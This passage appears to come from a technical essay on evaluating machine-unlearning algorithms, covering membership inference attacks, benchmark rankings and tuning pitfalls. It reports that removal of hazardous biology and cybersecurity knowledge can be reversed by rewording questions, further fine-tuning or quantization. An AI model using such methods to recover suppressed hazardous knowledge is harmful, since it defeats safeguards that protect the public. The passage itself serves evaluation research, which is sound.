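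*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) presents U-LiRA, an attack of this second type that adapts LiRA to unlearning. For each picture, U-LiRA collects the confidence of models that trained on the picture and then unlearned it, and of models that never trained on it. It fits a bell curve to each group's confidence values and checks which curve better explains the confidence of the model under attack.

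Hayes and colleagues trained 256 small classifiers on random halves of CIFAR10's training pictures. They then ran each unlearning algorithm on 40 forget sets per classifier, each containing 200 pictures of one class, which gave 10,240 unlearned models per algorithm. They used half of these models to build the attack and half to test it. They compared it with the best single-rule attack they could find, which had the advantage of training on labelled examples from the model it attacked.

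Before unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. The two most successful algorithms reduced the single-rule attack's accuracy to below 55%. One was SCRUB, which pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original model's and keeps those on the retain set close. The other continues training the model on the retain set with a penalty that drives many parameters towards zero. Against these two algorithms, U-LiRA's advantage over guessing, which is right 50% of the time, was two to three times the single-rule attack's. For example, if the single-rule attack was right 54% of the time, U-LiRA would be right 58% to 62% of the time.

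The order of the algorithms was nonetheless similar under both attacks. Hayes and colleagues suggest that an attack that needs less compute may be enough to tell which of two algorithms is better, even though it overestimates how well both protect privacy. This is good evidence for rankings, but it comes from one class of one dataset, and the accuracies are averages over all the pictures.

Results varied across individual pictures, and every algorithm made some withdrawn pictures easier to detect than before. The attack also did better than before on nearly 70% of the retained pictures after NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with further training on the retain set.

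Hayes and colleagues also fine-tuned PaLM 2, a language model from Google, on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses and 300 they had written for later removal. On invented private details and false answers, U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below 80% during unlearning. On random strings of characters, it fell sharply after two passes of fine-tuning, then returned to its original level by the tenth because over-forgetting had made the strings conspicuous. The ranking of two algorithms could therefore depend on when each one stops.

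A later evaluation framework, RULI, also measures leakage for each example. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that evaluations should also include forget sets that are hard to unlearn. Including them affects rankings because a model memorises little about typical pictures. If it memorised only five of 200 random pictures, an algorithm that unlearns all five and one that unlearns none would differ on only 2.5% of the forget set, so their average scores would be nearly the same.

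Even if a strong attack fails on a picture, that doesn't prove the picture's influence is gone. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) describes how an example safe from membership inference can become vulnerable when the rest of the training data changes. An attack might fail on a man's picture today and succeed after other users withdraw theirs.

### Rewording the question

The survey *Unlearning Imperative* (2025) points out that a low score on a similarity measure such as ROUGE doesn't guarantee forgetting, because a model can give the same content in other words. An evaluator can also reword the question.

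Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, did this with two algorithms, LLMU and RMU. The version of LLMU they used combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for departing from the original model on other text. RMU pushes the model's internal activity on the forget set towards a fixed random pattern, while keeping its activity on retained text unchanged. They applied both to two small language models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. One task was to remove knowledge of biology using Wikipedia articles, and the other was to remove the hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge that the WMDP benchmark tests.

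They measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where lower accuracy suggests more forgetting. They then rephrased or translated the questions, or put answered questions on another subject before them, and recorded the highest accuracy across these versions. Finally, they trained the unlearned models further on ordinary web text and asked the original questions again. Each table cell gives LLMU's accuracy and then RMU's, in percent.

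| | Original model | Plain questions | Most effective rewording | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, Wikipedia biology | 64.6 | 7.4, 9.7 | 25.9, 29.8 | 64.7, 59.9 |
| Llama, Wikipedia biology | 69.6 | 11.7, 13.6 | 39.6, 37.6 | 71.3, 69.5 |
| Zephyr, hazardous biology | 66.3 | 18.5, 14.6 | 25.4, 29.3 | 66.2, 65.7 |
| Llama, hazardous biology | 71.0 | 3.0, 10.8 | 37.4, 21.3 | 72.7, 72.0 |
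| Zephyr, cybersecurity | 42.0 | 14.3, 10.6 | 14.3, 24.1 | 41.8, 41.1 |
| Llama, cybersecurity | 46.6 | 1.0, 6.0 | 17.8, 16.4 | 47.1, 46.8 |

On plain questions, LLMU appears to forget more in four of the six rows. Rewording the questions, which is a stronger test, reverses the order of the two algorithms in every row except the first. Kendall's rank correlation is the number of pairs that keep their order minus the number that reverse it, divided by the total number of pairs. Here it is (1 − 5) / 6, or −0.67. A value of 1 would mean that rewording never changed the order.

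Six pairs are too few to treat −0.67 as a general estimate, and they aren't independent, because the hazardous biology and cybersecurity rows come from the same models. Three of the five reversals end in gaps of less than 4 percentage points, which could be noise. Doshi and Stickland report no margins of error for these figures and found that results varied a lot between saved copies of a model. The reversal for Llama on hazardous biology is much larger, with LLMU leading by 8 points on plain questions and trailing by 16 after rewording.

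After rewording, the order of LLMU and RMU also depends on the model. LLMU has the lower accuracy in all three Zephyr rows, and RMU does in all three Llama rows.

The low scores on plain questions come largely from missing answers. Each question has four options, so a model that guessed every time would get about 25% right. After LLMU, Llama got 1.0% of the cybersecurity questions right, but it was right on 51.4% of those it answered, so it answered about 2% of them. Under the most effective rewording, it answered about 38% of the questions. It got 46.8% of those right, almost the same as the original model's accuracy, so LLMU had mostly stopped the model from answering without making its answers worse.

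Rewording can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. After RMU, Zephyr answered about a quarter of the biology questions in their original wording and got 38.6% of those right. With the most effective rewording, it answered nearly all the questions, but its accuracy on those it answered fell to 31.2%, not far above chance. Its score across all questions rose from 9.7% to 29.8% mainly because it guessed more often.

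If we count only the plain questions each model answered, RMU has the lower accuracy in all six rows. This gives a third ranking of the same two algorithms. It isn't clearly fairer, since a model may answer mainly the questions it is most likely to get right.

### Small changes to the parameters

Quantization, which rounds a model's parameters, can restore most of the knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. In one example from *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, a model unlearned with a version of gradient ascent kept 13% of its original knowledge of some books before quantization and about 89% after. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that on a benchmark of news articles, unlearned models kept 13% of the original model's knowledge on average at full precision and about 54% after 4-bit quantization.

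*QUAIL* (2026) explains the mechanism. Quantization with N bits divides the range of the parameters into buckets of width

Δ = (w_max − w_min) / 2^N

and gives every parameter in a bucket the same value. If unlearning changes a parameter by δ, where δ is smaller than Δ, and the parameter could have been anywhere in its bucket, the chance that it stays in the same bucket is 1 − δ/Δ.

Suppose the parameters range from −1 to 1 and unlearning changes each by 0.01. Rounding them to 4 bits sorts them into 16 buckets, each 0.125 wide, so a parameter stays in the same bucket 92% of the time. This cancels most of the unlearning and returns the model almost to its original state. With 8 bits, the buckets are only 0.0078 wide, so a change of 0.01 always moves a parameter to a different one.

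Quantization should therefore affect some algorithms more than others. With 4 bits, an algorithm that changes each parameter by 0.1 moves 80% of them to new buckets, while one that changes each by 0.01 moves only 8%. The second algorithm might have ranked first at full precision, because small changes tend to harm utility less. The rise from 13% to 54% is an average, so we can't tell from it whether quantization reversed any rankings. Every algorithm might have worsened by about 40 points, or some might have lost nearly all their measured unlearning while others barely changed.

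The same 2026 paper describes many unlearned models as sitting in a "sharp" minimum, where they seem to have forgotten only while their parameters stay close to their current values. If so, a little further training could bring the knowledge back for the same reason rounding does.

Doshi and Stickland's results fit this explanation. After further training on web text, eleven of the twelve unlearned models were within 2 points of the original model's accuracy. RMU's accuracy was lower in all six rows, but five of the gaps were also under 2 points, so the scores barely distinguished the algorithms. Doshi and Stickland conclude that the algorithms had taught the models a filter that blocks harmful questions. The models recovered too quickly for relearning biology from the web text to be a likely explanation. Giving the same further training to a model that had never learned the subject would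 have shown whether the web text could account for the recovery.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) also warns that ordinary accuracy tests can mislead. It tests whether unlearning can be reversed by training the model for one more pass over the forget set. As with OpenUnlearning's relearning test, the result means little without a retrained model for comparison.

Later unlearning requests also change the parameters. Wang and colleagues removed five classes from CIFAR10 one after another, starting with airplanes. Several algorithms at first had a detection rate above 30% for airplanes, but the rate dropped markedly after they also removed cars. Gradient ascent began with near-perfect scores and lost much of its lead after the second request, while retraining stayed near-perfect throughout. Wang and colleagues take these drops as a sign that later updates can reactivate data the model had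 seemed to forget. They also suggest that removing cars may have weakened the model's ability to tell cars from airplanes, in which case the score could have dropped without any of the airplanes' influence returning.

### Tuning to the metric

Developers usually choose an algorithm's settings by looking at a score, which makes that score a poor test of the result. For each combination of dataset, algorithm and model, Doshi and Stickland tried different settings, over roughly ten runs, until a saved copy of the model got less than 20% of the plain questions right and still performed acceptably on general tests. All the accuracies on plain questions are below 20% by design, so a small difference between two of them, such as 11.7% and 13.6%, may only reflect which copy happened to pass first. Doshi and Stickland didn't use the reworded questions to select copies, so accuracy on those questions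 gives a fairer comparison. For RMU on Zephyr with the WMDP data, they used a model that RMU's developers had released.

The NeurIPS competition raised a similar problem. Its entrants designed their algorithms to do well on the forgetting score F, whereas the older methods they beat were built for other measures. SCRUB, for example, can choose its stopping point by matching the model's average error on the forget set to its error on similar unseen examples, but F is calculated from each picture separately. Some of the entrants' lead may come from better unlearning and some from designing for F. Researchers could separate the two by tuning the older methods for F as well, or by comparing all the algorithms on a measure that nobody had tuned for.

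If a metric captured efficacy perfectly, tuning an algorithm to it would simply improve unlearning. Hayes and colleagues tried to build an algorithm that would pass their own attack, U-LiRA. For each random string, they worked out the probability that a model that had never seen it would give it, and stopped unlearning the string once its probability fell to that level. But the probabilities of many strings kept falling after that, probably because unlearning the remaining strings made the model treat any random string as unlikely. U-LiRA was right less often than without the tuning, but it was still right more than 75% of the time, so the algorithm was far from passing.

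Exploiting an attack's assumptions can be easier. U-LiRA uses only the average and spread of each group of confidences. Suppose the retrained models' logits follow a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while half of the unlearned models have a logit of exactly 1 and the other half exactly 3. The unlearned models' logits also have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so U-LiRA fits the same curve to both groups and does no better than chance, even though a plot of the values would immediately show the difference.

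Hayes and colleagues built a similar artificial case, in which U-LiRA had an accuracy of about 58% and an attack that matched the actual shape of the data had an accuracy of nearly 80%. For one real CIFAR10 image, the figures were 50.1% and 55.6%. The researchers note that a developer could give almost any model's outputs a two-peaked shape without retraining it. This would improve the model's score without changing its parameters or reducing the forget set's influence on them. The better attack would greatly lower this model's score but might hardly affect the score of a model with bell-shaped outputs.

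### When changed outputs are enough

A company may not need to remove the information. If people can use its model only through its website, and the company just wants the model to stop answering questions about weapons, a filter inside the model is enough as long as users can't get around it. The reworded questions are the right test of this, because users can phrase their questions however they like. Further training matters only if customers can fine-tune the model, as some providers allow.

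This changes if the company publishes the parameters, because anyone can then round them (quantization) or train them further. Quantization can matter even if the company keeps the parameters private. If it runs a 4-bit version to save memory, it has to test that version's answers.

Changing a model's outputs is enough for the users who withdrew their photographs only if the new outputs match what a model retrained without those photographs would produce. A filter usually won't achieve this.

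The choice between two algorithms can depend on the aim. For hazardous biology on Llama, LLMU does better on the plain benchmark, at 3.0% against 10.8% for RMU. A company that controls access to its model should put more weight on the reworded questions, where RMU does better, at 21.3% against 37.4%. If the company plans to publish the parameters, neither algorithm is adequate, because further training brings both models back above 70%.

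## How should forgetting and utility be combined in one ranking?

An algorithm can remove every trace of the forget set by ruining the model, so a ranking must also account for utility. But with two criteria, many pairs of algorithms have no clear winner.

One algorithm *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both criteria and better on at least one. The table shows four invented algorithms, each scored from 0 to 1 on both criteria.

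| | Forgetting | Utility | Arithmetic mean | Product | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| L | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| M | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| N | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.51 |

L dominates N. In every other pair, one algorithm forgets more and the other keeps more utility, so dominance leaves those pairs unranked and gives only a *partial order*.

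Ranking K against L requires deciding how much utility a given improvement in forgetting is worth. In a weighted arithmetic mean, K beats L whenever forgetting has more than half of the weight. The type of average also affects the ranking. No weighted arithmetic mean can put M first, because M scores 0.64 under any weights, while either K or L scores at least 0.65. But M has the highest product and harmonic mean, since a low value on either criterion reduces these more than it reduces an arithmetic mean.

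### The NeurIPS competition: a product

For the age-prediction competition, Triantafillou and colleagues multiplied the forgetting score F, which measures how hard it is to tell an algorithm's models from retrained ones, by two accuracy ratios:

The final score is the forgetting score F multiplied by two ratios, which are the unlearned model's accuracy divided by the retrained model's accuracy on the retain set and on the test set.

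If both accuracies are 10% below the retrained model's, the algorithm loses 19% of its F. The formula doesn't cap the ratios at 1, so it also rewards an algorithm for being more accurate than the retrained model. This reward could hardly matter in the competition, because the original model already got 98.98% of the training pictures and 96.43% of the test pictures right.

The entry called Sebastian had the highest F, but the utility adjustment also lowered its score the most. It resets the 99% of weights with the smallest values in the network's main layers, then trains the model on the retain set. Triantafillou and colleagues expect such heavy pruning to cause a large loss of accuracy. SCRUB had high accuracy but a low F, so neither method is better on both measures.

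The product implicitly weights forgetting against utility, and that weighting depends on how F awards points. A picture's points halve with each rise of 0.5 in its ε, so a 0.5 rise on every picture halves the final score, as would losing half of the test accuracy. If the organisers had reduced the points by a tenth for each step instead, the same rise in ε would have lowered the score only as much as losing a tenth of the test accuracy, and utility would have counted for much more.

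Other researchers combine the criteria using the "Average Gap", which averages the absolute differences between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracies on the forget, retain and test sets. Retraining gets the best possible value, zero. A difference of one percentage point on the forget set counts as much as one on the test set. Triantafillou and colleagues say it isn't clear in advance when any of these methods is preferable to another.

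### SemEval-2025: an average with a minimum

*SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on removing sensitive content from language models. Teams submitted code, and the organisers ran it on forget and retain sets that the teams had never seen. The data contained invented short stories, invented biographies with details such as phone numbers, and real biographies from Wikipedia.

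The final score is the arithmetic mean of three numbers:

- The *task aggregate* covers three types of document, two tests (completing a document and answering questions about it) and two sets (forget and retain). It is the harmonic mean of the twelve results, with the forget-set results reversed so that higher is better.
- The *MIA score* is 1 − 2 · |AUC − 0.5|, where AUC measures how well a membership inference attack distinguishes forgotten biographies from similar ones the model never saw. It is 1 if the attack does no better than chance.
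- *Utility* is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

For the larger, 7-billion-parameter model, the organisers also disqualified any entry whose MMLU accuracy fell below 0.371, which is 75% of the original model's 0.494. The table shows the top five teams and one disqualified team, SHA256. The last column uses a harmonic mean instead of the arithmetic mean.

| | Task aggregate | MIA score | MMLU | Final score | Harmonic mean |
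|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA256 (disqualified) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 | 0.518 |
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 | 0.646 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 | 0.125 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 | 0.281 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 | 0.351 |
| ishumei-Chinchunmei | 0.496 | 0 | 0.481 | 0.326 | 0 |

Without the minimum, SHA256 would have won with a model that had lost most of its measured general knowledge. *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) reports a 46% decrease in MMLU accuracy. The loss of knowledge was greater, because guessing alone gets about 25% of the questions right. SHA256's model scored only 2.5 percentage points above guessing, compared with 24.4 for the original model.

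The average needs a minimum MMLU accuracy because its three numbers have equal weight but very different ranges. Destroying all of the model's knowledge lowers MMLU from 0.494 to about 0.25, which reduces the final score by only 0.08, while the MIA score can change it by 0.33. A model with random parameters would have a task aggregate near 0, an MIA score near 1 and an MMLU accuracy of about 0.25. Its final score would be about 0.42, higher than the fourth-placed team's. If we rescale MMLU so that guessing counts as 0 and the original model as 1, AILS-NTUA beats SHA256 by 0.82 to 0.65, and no one needs to be disqualified.

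The harmonic mean also puts AILS-NTUA ahead of SHA256, but it reverses the order of the next three teams. ZJUKLAB came second in the competition despite an MIA score of only 0.048, because its task aggregate was high. Ramakrishna and colleagues take that MIA score as a sign that the information was still partly in the model. The score alone can't show this, because it could come from an AUC of either 0.976 or 0.024, and the lower value would suggest over-forgetting. The team's own paper, *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), argues that attack scores and measures of word overlap are not enough to judge unlearning.

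The organisers set no minimum MMLU accuracy for the smaller, 1-billion-parameter model because it did little better than guessing even before unlearning. The top five teams all had accuracies between 0.242 and 0.250, so a third of the final score was nearly the same for all of them.

The winning 7-billion-parameter model also reportedly produced garbage text for certain prompts, a loss of utility that none of the three numbers reflected.

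### OpenUnlearning: a harmonic mean

Dorna and colleagues ranked eight algorithms on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. They say they follow SemEval's ranking procedure, but they combine the three components with a harmonic mean, while SemEval uses an arithmetic mean.

The memorization component is the harmonic mean of 1 minus each of four metrics: Extraction Strength, Exact Memorization, Paraphrased Probability and Truth Ratio. Despite the name, a higher value means *less* knowledge remains. The privacy component measures how closely the results of four membership inference attacks match those for a retrained model. The utility component combines TOFU's utility measure with a check that the model still answers questions about the forgotten authors in fluent language. The original model scores 1 on utility.

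RMU, described earlier, disrupts the model's internal activity on the forget set. The other seven algorithms work as follows:

- GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.
- NPO makes the original answers less likely than they were under the original model, and pushes less hard as they become rare.
- SimNPO is a version of NPO that doesn't compare the answers with the original model's.
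- IdkNLL trains the model to answer "I don't know".
- IdkDPO trains it to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer.
- AltPO trains it to prefer plausible invented answers.
- UNDIAL trains it to imitate its own earlier predictions, with the forgotten words made less likely.

The table gives Dorna and colleagues' results, with a column of arithmetic means added. The last column is the harmonic mean of memorization and utility alone, from an alternative ranking in the paper's appendix.

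| | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic mean | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
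| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.59 | 0.87 |

The three components alone determine the order of only three of the 28 pairs among the eight algorithms. SimNPO dominates UNDIAL and IdkNLL, and AltPO dominates IdkDPO, with two ties at this level of rounding. The order of the other 25 pairs depends on how one combines the components.

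SimNPO's lead over RMU is tiny. Its harmonic mean is

3 / (1/0.32 + 1/0.63 + 1/1.00) = 0.525,

and RMU's is

3 / (1/0.47 + 1/0.50 + 1/0.61) = 0.520.

If memorization had 35% of the weight instead of a third, and privacy and utility shared the rest equally, RMU would come first. The four algorithms that score 0.14 or 0.15 are too close to rank. Three of them have a privacy score of 0.06, and rounding error in that figure alone could change their harmonic means by about 0.01 in either direction.

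GradDiff has the highest memorization score and the lowest privacy score, so it comes last by harmonic mean but second by arithmetic mean. When the ranking leaves out privacy, GradDiff comes first and SimNPO falls to sixth. Dorna and colleagues explain that leaving out privacy favours over-forgetting. They note that different ranking schemes can give very different orders, and they don't claim to have found the ideal scheme.

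### When retraining doesn't come first

The retrained model scores only 0.58 under the harmonic mean of all three components, even though it was never trained on the forgotten authors. Its weakest component is memorization, at 0.31, because a model can predict many ordinary words correctly and may have a Truth Ratio near 0.5 even without training on an author. Complete removal therefore corresponds to a memorization score of 0.31 on this scale.

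An algorithm could score higher than retraining by over-forgetting. With components of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.95, its harmonic mean would be 0.78. The privacy component gives some protection against this, because it falls when a model's behaviour moves away from the retrained model's, but a privacy score of 0.90 would be far too high to cancel the gain.

The alternative ranking lacks even this protection. The paper repeats retraining's score of 0.58 in that ranking, but that score includes privacy. The harmonic mean of memorization and utility alone is 2 × 0.31 × 0.99 / (0.31 + 0.99), or 0.47, which places retraining behind six of the eight algorithms.

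One fix is to score memorization by its closeness to the retrained model's value, as the privacy component already does. For example, the score could be the smaller of the two memorization values divided by the larger. SimNPO then gets 0.31/0.32, or 0.97, while RMU gets 0.66 and GradDiff 0.32. Retraining then has a harmonic mean of almost 1, followed by SimNPO at 0.83, UNDIAL at 0.66 and RMU at 0.58.

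After this change, SimNPO has the best score of the eight on all three components, so it comes first whatever the weights. This is a much better argument for SimNPO than its lead of 0.005 in the original ranking. Dorna and colleagues note that SimNPO's memorization score stays close to the retrained model's.

The argument applies when the aim is to match a retrained model. If the aim is instead to keep a model from revealing hazardous knowledge, GradDiff's memorization score of 0.97 might be an advantage, and its poor privacy score might not matter. The three components would then need different weights or definitions.

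### Comparing algorithms at the same utility

Researchers can bring all the algorithms to the same utility and compare only how much each one forgets, instead of weighting utility against forgetting. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Qizhou Wang et al., 2024) proposes a way to do this. In its example, plain gradient ascent removed more of the target knowledge than NPO, but NPO kept more of the other knowledge, so neither was better on both.

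Their method blends the model's parameters from before and after unlearning:

blended parameters = (1 − α) · original parameters + α · unlearned parameters.

Wang and colleagues blend each parameter's values from before and after unlearning. The weight α is 0 for the original model and 1 for the unlearned one, so a parameter that went from 0.30 to 0.50 becomes 0.42 at α = 0.6. They look for the largest α at which the model keeps a set share of its original Extraction Strength on data it was meant to remember. The share was 95% for Phi-1.5, a small language model, and 90% for Llama-2-7B. They then compare Extraction Strength on the forget set, where lower is better.

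They prefer blending to changing an algorithm's settings because the results are very sensitive to those settings, and even intensive tuning often failed to restore enough utility. Blending also takes much less computation because it doesn't require rerunning the unlearning.

The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B after removing 1%, 5% or 10% of TOFU. Each cell gives Extraction Strength on the retained data, then on the forget set. KL is gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained data, and PO trains the model to answer "I don't know".

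| | 1% removed | 5% removed | 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.828, 0.804 | 0.828, 0.774 | 0.828, 0.831 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.754, 0.133 | 0.778, 0.703 | 0.702, 0.492 |
| GradDiff | 0.747, 0.029 | 0.743, 0.339 | 0.777, 0.098 |
| KL | 0.734, 0.052 | 0.721, 0.095 | 0.777, 0.279 |
| NPO | 0.738, 0.254 | 0.721, 0.110 | 0.777, 0.370 |
| PO | 0.751, 0.239 | 0.772, 0.550 | 0.754, 0.740 |
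| RMU | 0.756, 0.509 | 0.711, 0.403 | 0.787, 0.753 |

The method works best in the last column, where GradDiff, KL and NPO have nearly the same score on retained data, so a difference in utility can't explain why GradDiff forgets the most of the three and NPO the least. But when the researchers repeated the test with reworded answers, all three had forget-set scores between 0.120 and 0.124, and NPO kept slightly more of the retained data. GradDiff may therefore be better mainly at removing the exact wording.

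Elsewhere the match is rough. Keeping 90% of 0.828 requires a score of at least 0.745 on the retained data, but seven of the eighteen results fall below that, one as low as 0.702. This may be because the published search procedure returns the last value of α it tried, even if the blended model failed the requirement.

These differences can affect the ranking. On the 5% task, KL lost 0.107 on the retained data and gained 0.678 in forgetting, or about 0.06 in forgetting for each 0.01 lost. GradDiff kept 0.022 more than KL on the retained data and trails it by 0.24 in forgetting. If the same rate applied to GradDiff, the 0.022 would account for about 0.14 of that gap. More precise matching might therefore greatly narrow KL's lead.

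The order of gradient ascent and NPO also reverses between tasks. Gradient ascent dominates NPO when 1% of the data is removed, but NPO dominates when 10% is removed.

### What matching assumes

The method requires blending to give a smooth path from the original model to the unlearned one. Wang and colleagues plotted this path for two language models and four algorithms on the 5% task, and found that Extraction Strength generally changed steadily in one direction as α rose, which supports the method for those cases. Another algorithm might reach a good model through poor intermediate blends, and the comparison would then underrate it.

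The result also describes the blended model, so a ranking of blends is most useful to a company willing to deploy one. A company that plans to use an algorithm's actual output needs to know how that output performs.

Dorna and colleagues object that the method measures both forgetting and utility with Extraction Strength alone. It doesn't test privacy, though such a test could reveal over-forgetting, and it doesn't check whether the model still gives fluent answers about the forgotten subject. Wang and colleagues deliberately left out metrics that need a retrained model, so an Extraction Strength of zero on the forget set always counts as best, even if a retrained model would score higher.

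If a retrained model is available, replacing Extraction Strength with the distance from that model would solve the problem of over-forgetting. Evaluators would still have to choose a utility level at which to compare algorithms, because the ranking at 90% of the original utility may differ from the ranking at 99%.

### Trade-off curves

Researchers can avoid choosing a single utility level by plotting results at several. They run each algorithm with a range of settings, or blend its output with the original model at a range of α values, and plot each result's forgetting against its utility. An algorithm's *trade-off curve* joins the results that none of its other results dominate.

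If one algorithm has a higher forgetting score at every level of utility, it ranks first without any need to weight forgetting against utility. If the algorithms' curves cross, the better choice depends on how much utility the user can accept losing, which a single ranking would hide. Suppose one algorithm has a forgetting score of 0.6 when it keeps 98% of the original utility and 0.7 when it keeps 90%, while another scores 0.5 and 0.8 at the same levels. A hospital that can accept only a 2% loss should choose the first, and a company that can accept a 10% loss should choose the second.

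Triantafillou and colleagues published charts of this kind for the NeurIPS entries, with F plotted against accuracy on the retain set and on the test set. They used one configuration per method, so each method appears as a cluster of repeated runs instead of a curve. Kookmin and Seif kept high accuracy on the retain set but did worse on the test set, and Forget did the reverse, differences that can't be seen in the final score. F also varied more between runs than accuracy did, so a small lead in F may be due to chance even when the difference in utility is clear.

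Such charts can't show whether Sebastian would still have led on F with a setting that harmed accuracy less. Its position depends on its developer's decision to reset 99% of the weights as well as on the method itself. To compare the methods, the organisers would need results for Sebastian with different amounts of pruning and for SCRUB with different stopping points, so they could check which method forgets more at the same accuracy.

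## When is the task really common, the gap real, and the ranking valid elsewhere?

An algorithm can score higher than a rival because its developers tuned it for longer, or because it used data that the rival didn't. To rule this out, researchers have to give every algorithm

- the same training data and forget set;
- the same starting model;
- the same access to retained data and any other data;
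- the same computing budget;
- the same tuning effort;
- the same rule for choosing the final model from the tuning runs.

Sharing files takes care of the first two, but the others are harder to arrange.

Unlearning algorithms differ in the data they need. In the NeurIPS competition on age prediction, entries could use the retain set, the forget set and a validation set. The Amnesiacs entry trained on the retain and validation sets. Sebastian and simple fine-tuning also don't use the forget set, while gradient ascent uses only the forget set. A company that no longer has its retained data can't run most of these algorithms, so it learns little from gradient ascent's low rank among them.

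Researchers can either cap computing time or report it. The competition gave each entry eight hours to produce 512 unlearned models, or about 56 seconds per model. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) reports the running times of 18 algorithms for image classifiers. Fifteen produced usable models on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, a common type of network. Gradient ascent was 40 times as fast as retraining, while the competition's winning entry, Fanchuan, was only three times as fast. A strict cap at a fifth of the retraining time would have excluded seven of the fifteen, including Kookmin, which came second in the competition and shares first place in the paper's overall rankings. Kookmin's developers might have found faster settings if they had needed to.

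Two papers may also use the same name for different algorithms. Dorna and colleagues note that NPO had one formula for the TOFU benchmark and another for MUSE. Triantafillou and colleagues added a final stage of training on the retain set to the random-label method to make it work more like the competition entries.

### Tuning effort

Dorna and colleagues ranked eight algorithms on TOFU and allowed each one 27 tuning trials, because tuning can greatly improve even simple methods. Giving each algorithm the same number of trials is fairer than not tuning them, but it doesn't make the searches equally thorough. Twenty-seven trials are enough to test 27 values of one setting or every combination of three values for three settings, but not every combination of two values for five settings, which would take 32.

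Extra trials also tend to raise an algorithm's best score by chance. Suppose all the settings are equally good and their scores vary only by chance, following a normal distribution. On average, the best of 27 trials will score about 2 standard deviations above the true value, and the best of three only 0.85. Reporting the best tuning score therefore gives the algorithm with 27 trials an advantage of more than one standard deviation. Researchers can remove this advantage by rerunning the chosen settings with new seeds and reporting the new scores.

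Cadet and colleagues ran three searches of 100 trials for each algorithm on each task, then used the best settings to unlearn ten original models trained from different seeds. Similarly, the competition organisers let teams use a public leaderboard to improve their entries for weeks, then based the final ranking on a new random division into retain and forget sets. They also kept the data, models and attack details secret to discourage teams from designing for one particular test.

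### The rule for choosing the final model

The 27 trials each produce a model, and researchers have to choose one. Dorna and colleagues chose using only memorization and utility, because their privacy measures need a retrained model and comparable unseen data, which developers rarely have. But privacy counted for a third of the final ranking. They warn that how researchers select models can significantly affect rankings.

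The table shows how this could happen with two invented settings of one algorithm. As in their ranking, a higher memorization score means less knowledge remains. I assume the tuning score is the harmonic mean of memorization and utility, and the final score is the harmonic mean of all three components.

| | Memorization | Utility | Privacy | Tuning score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive setting | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
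| Gentle setting | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The rule picks the aggressive setting, which puts the algorithm near the bottom of the ranking. With the gentle setting, it would have matched RMU, which came second. The algorithms with very low privacy scores in the real ranking might also have done better with other settings.

Cadet and colleagues avoided this mismatch by tuning for nearly the same quantities that they ranked. They minimised the differences in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models, plus a penalty if a simple membership inference attack succeeded. This makes the comparison fairer, but it requires a retrained model, which a company that uses approximate unlearning to avoid retraining wouldn't have. Its results might therefore be worse than the published ones.

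### Weak and badly tuned baselines

Researchers usually compare a new algorithm with a few older ones, called baselines. Cadet and colleagues found that most recent papers on image classifiers used only three: fine-tuning on the retain set, gradient ascent and training with random labels. They also note that earlier papers tended to run rival methods with default settings, which may have made those methods look worse than they are.

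Their own results show how much the choice of baseline matters. They tested each algorithm on nine tasks and sorted the results on each into a top, middle and bottom group. Gradient ascent never reached the top group on either of their main measures, so almost any new algorithm will look good beside it. They recommend replacing it with NegGrad+, which also trains on the retain set. Well-tuned fine-tuning, the simplest baseline, reached the top group for matching the retrained model's accuracy on eight of the nine tasks, and only Kookmin did as well.

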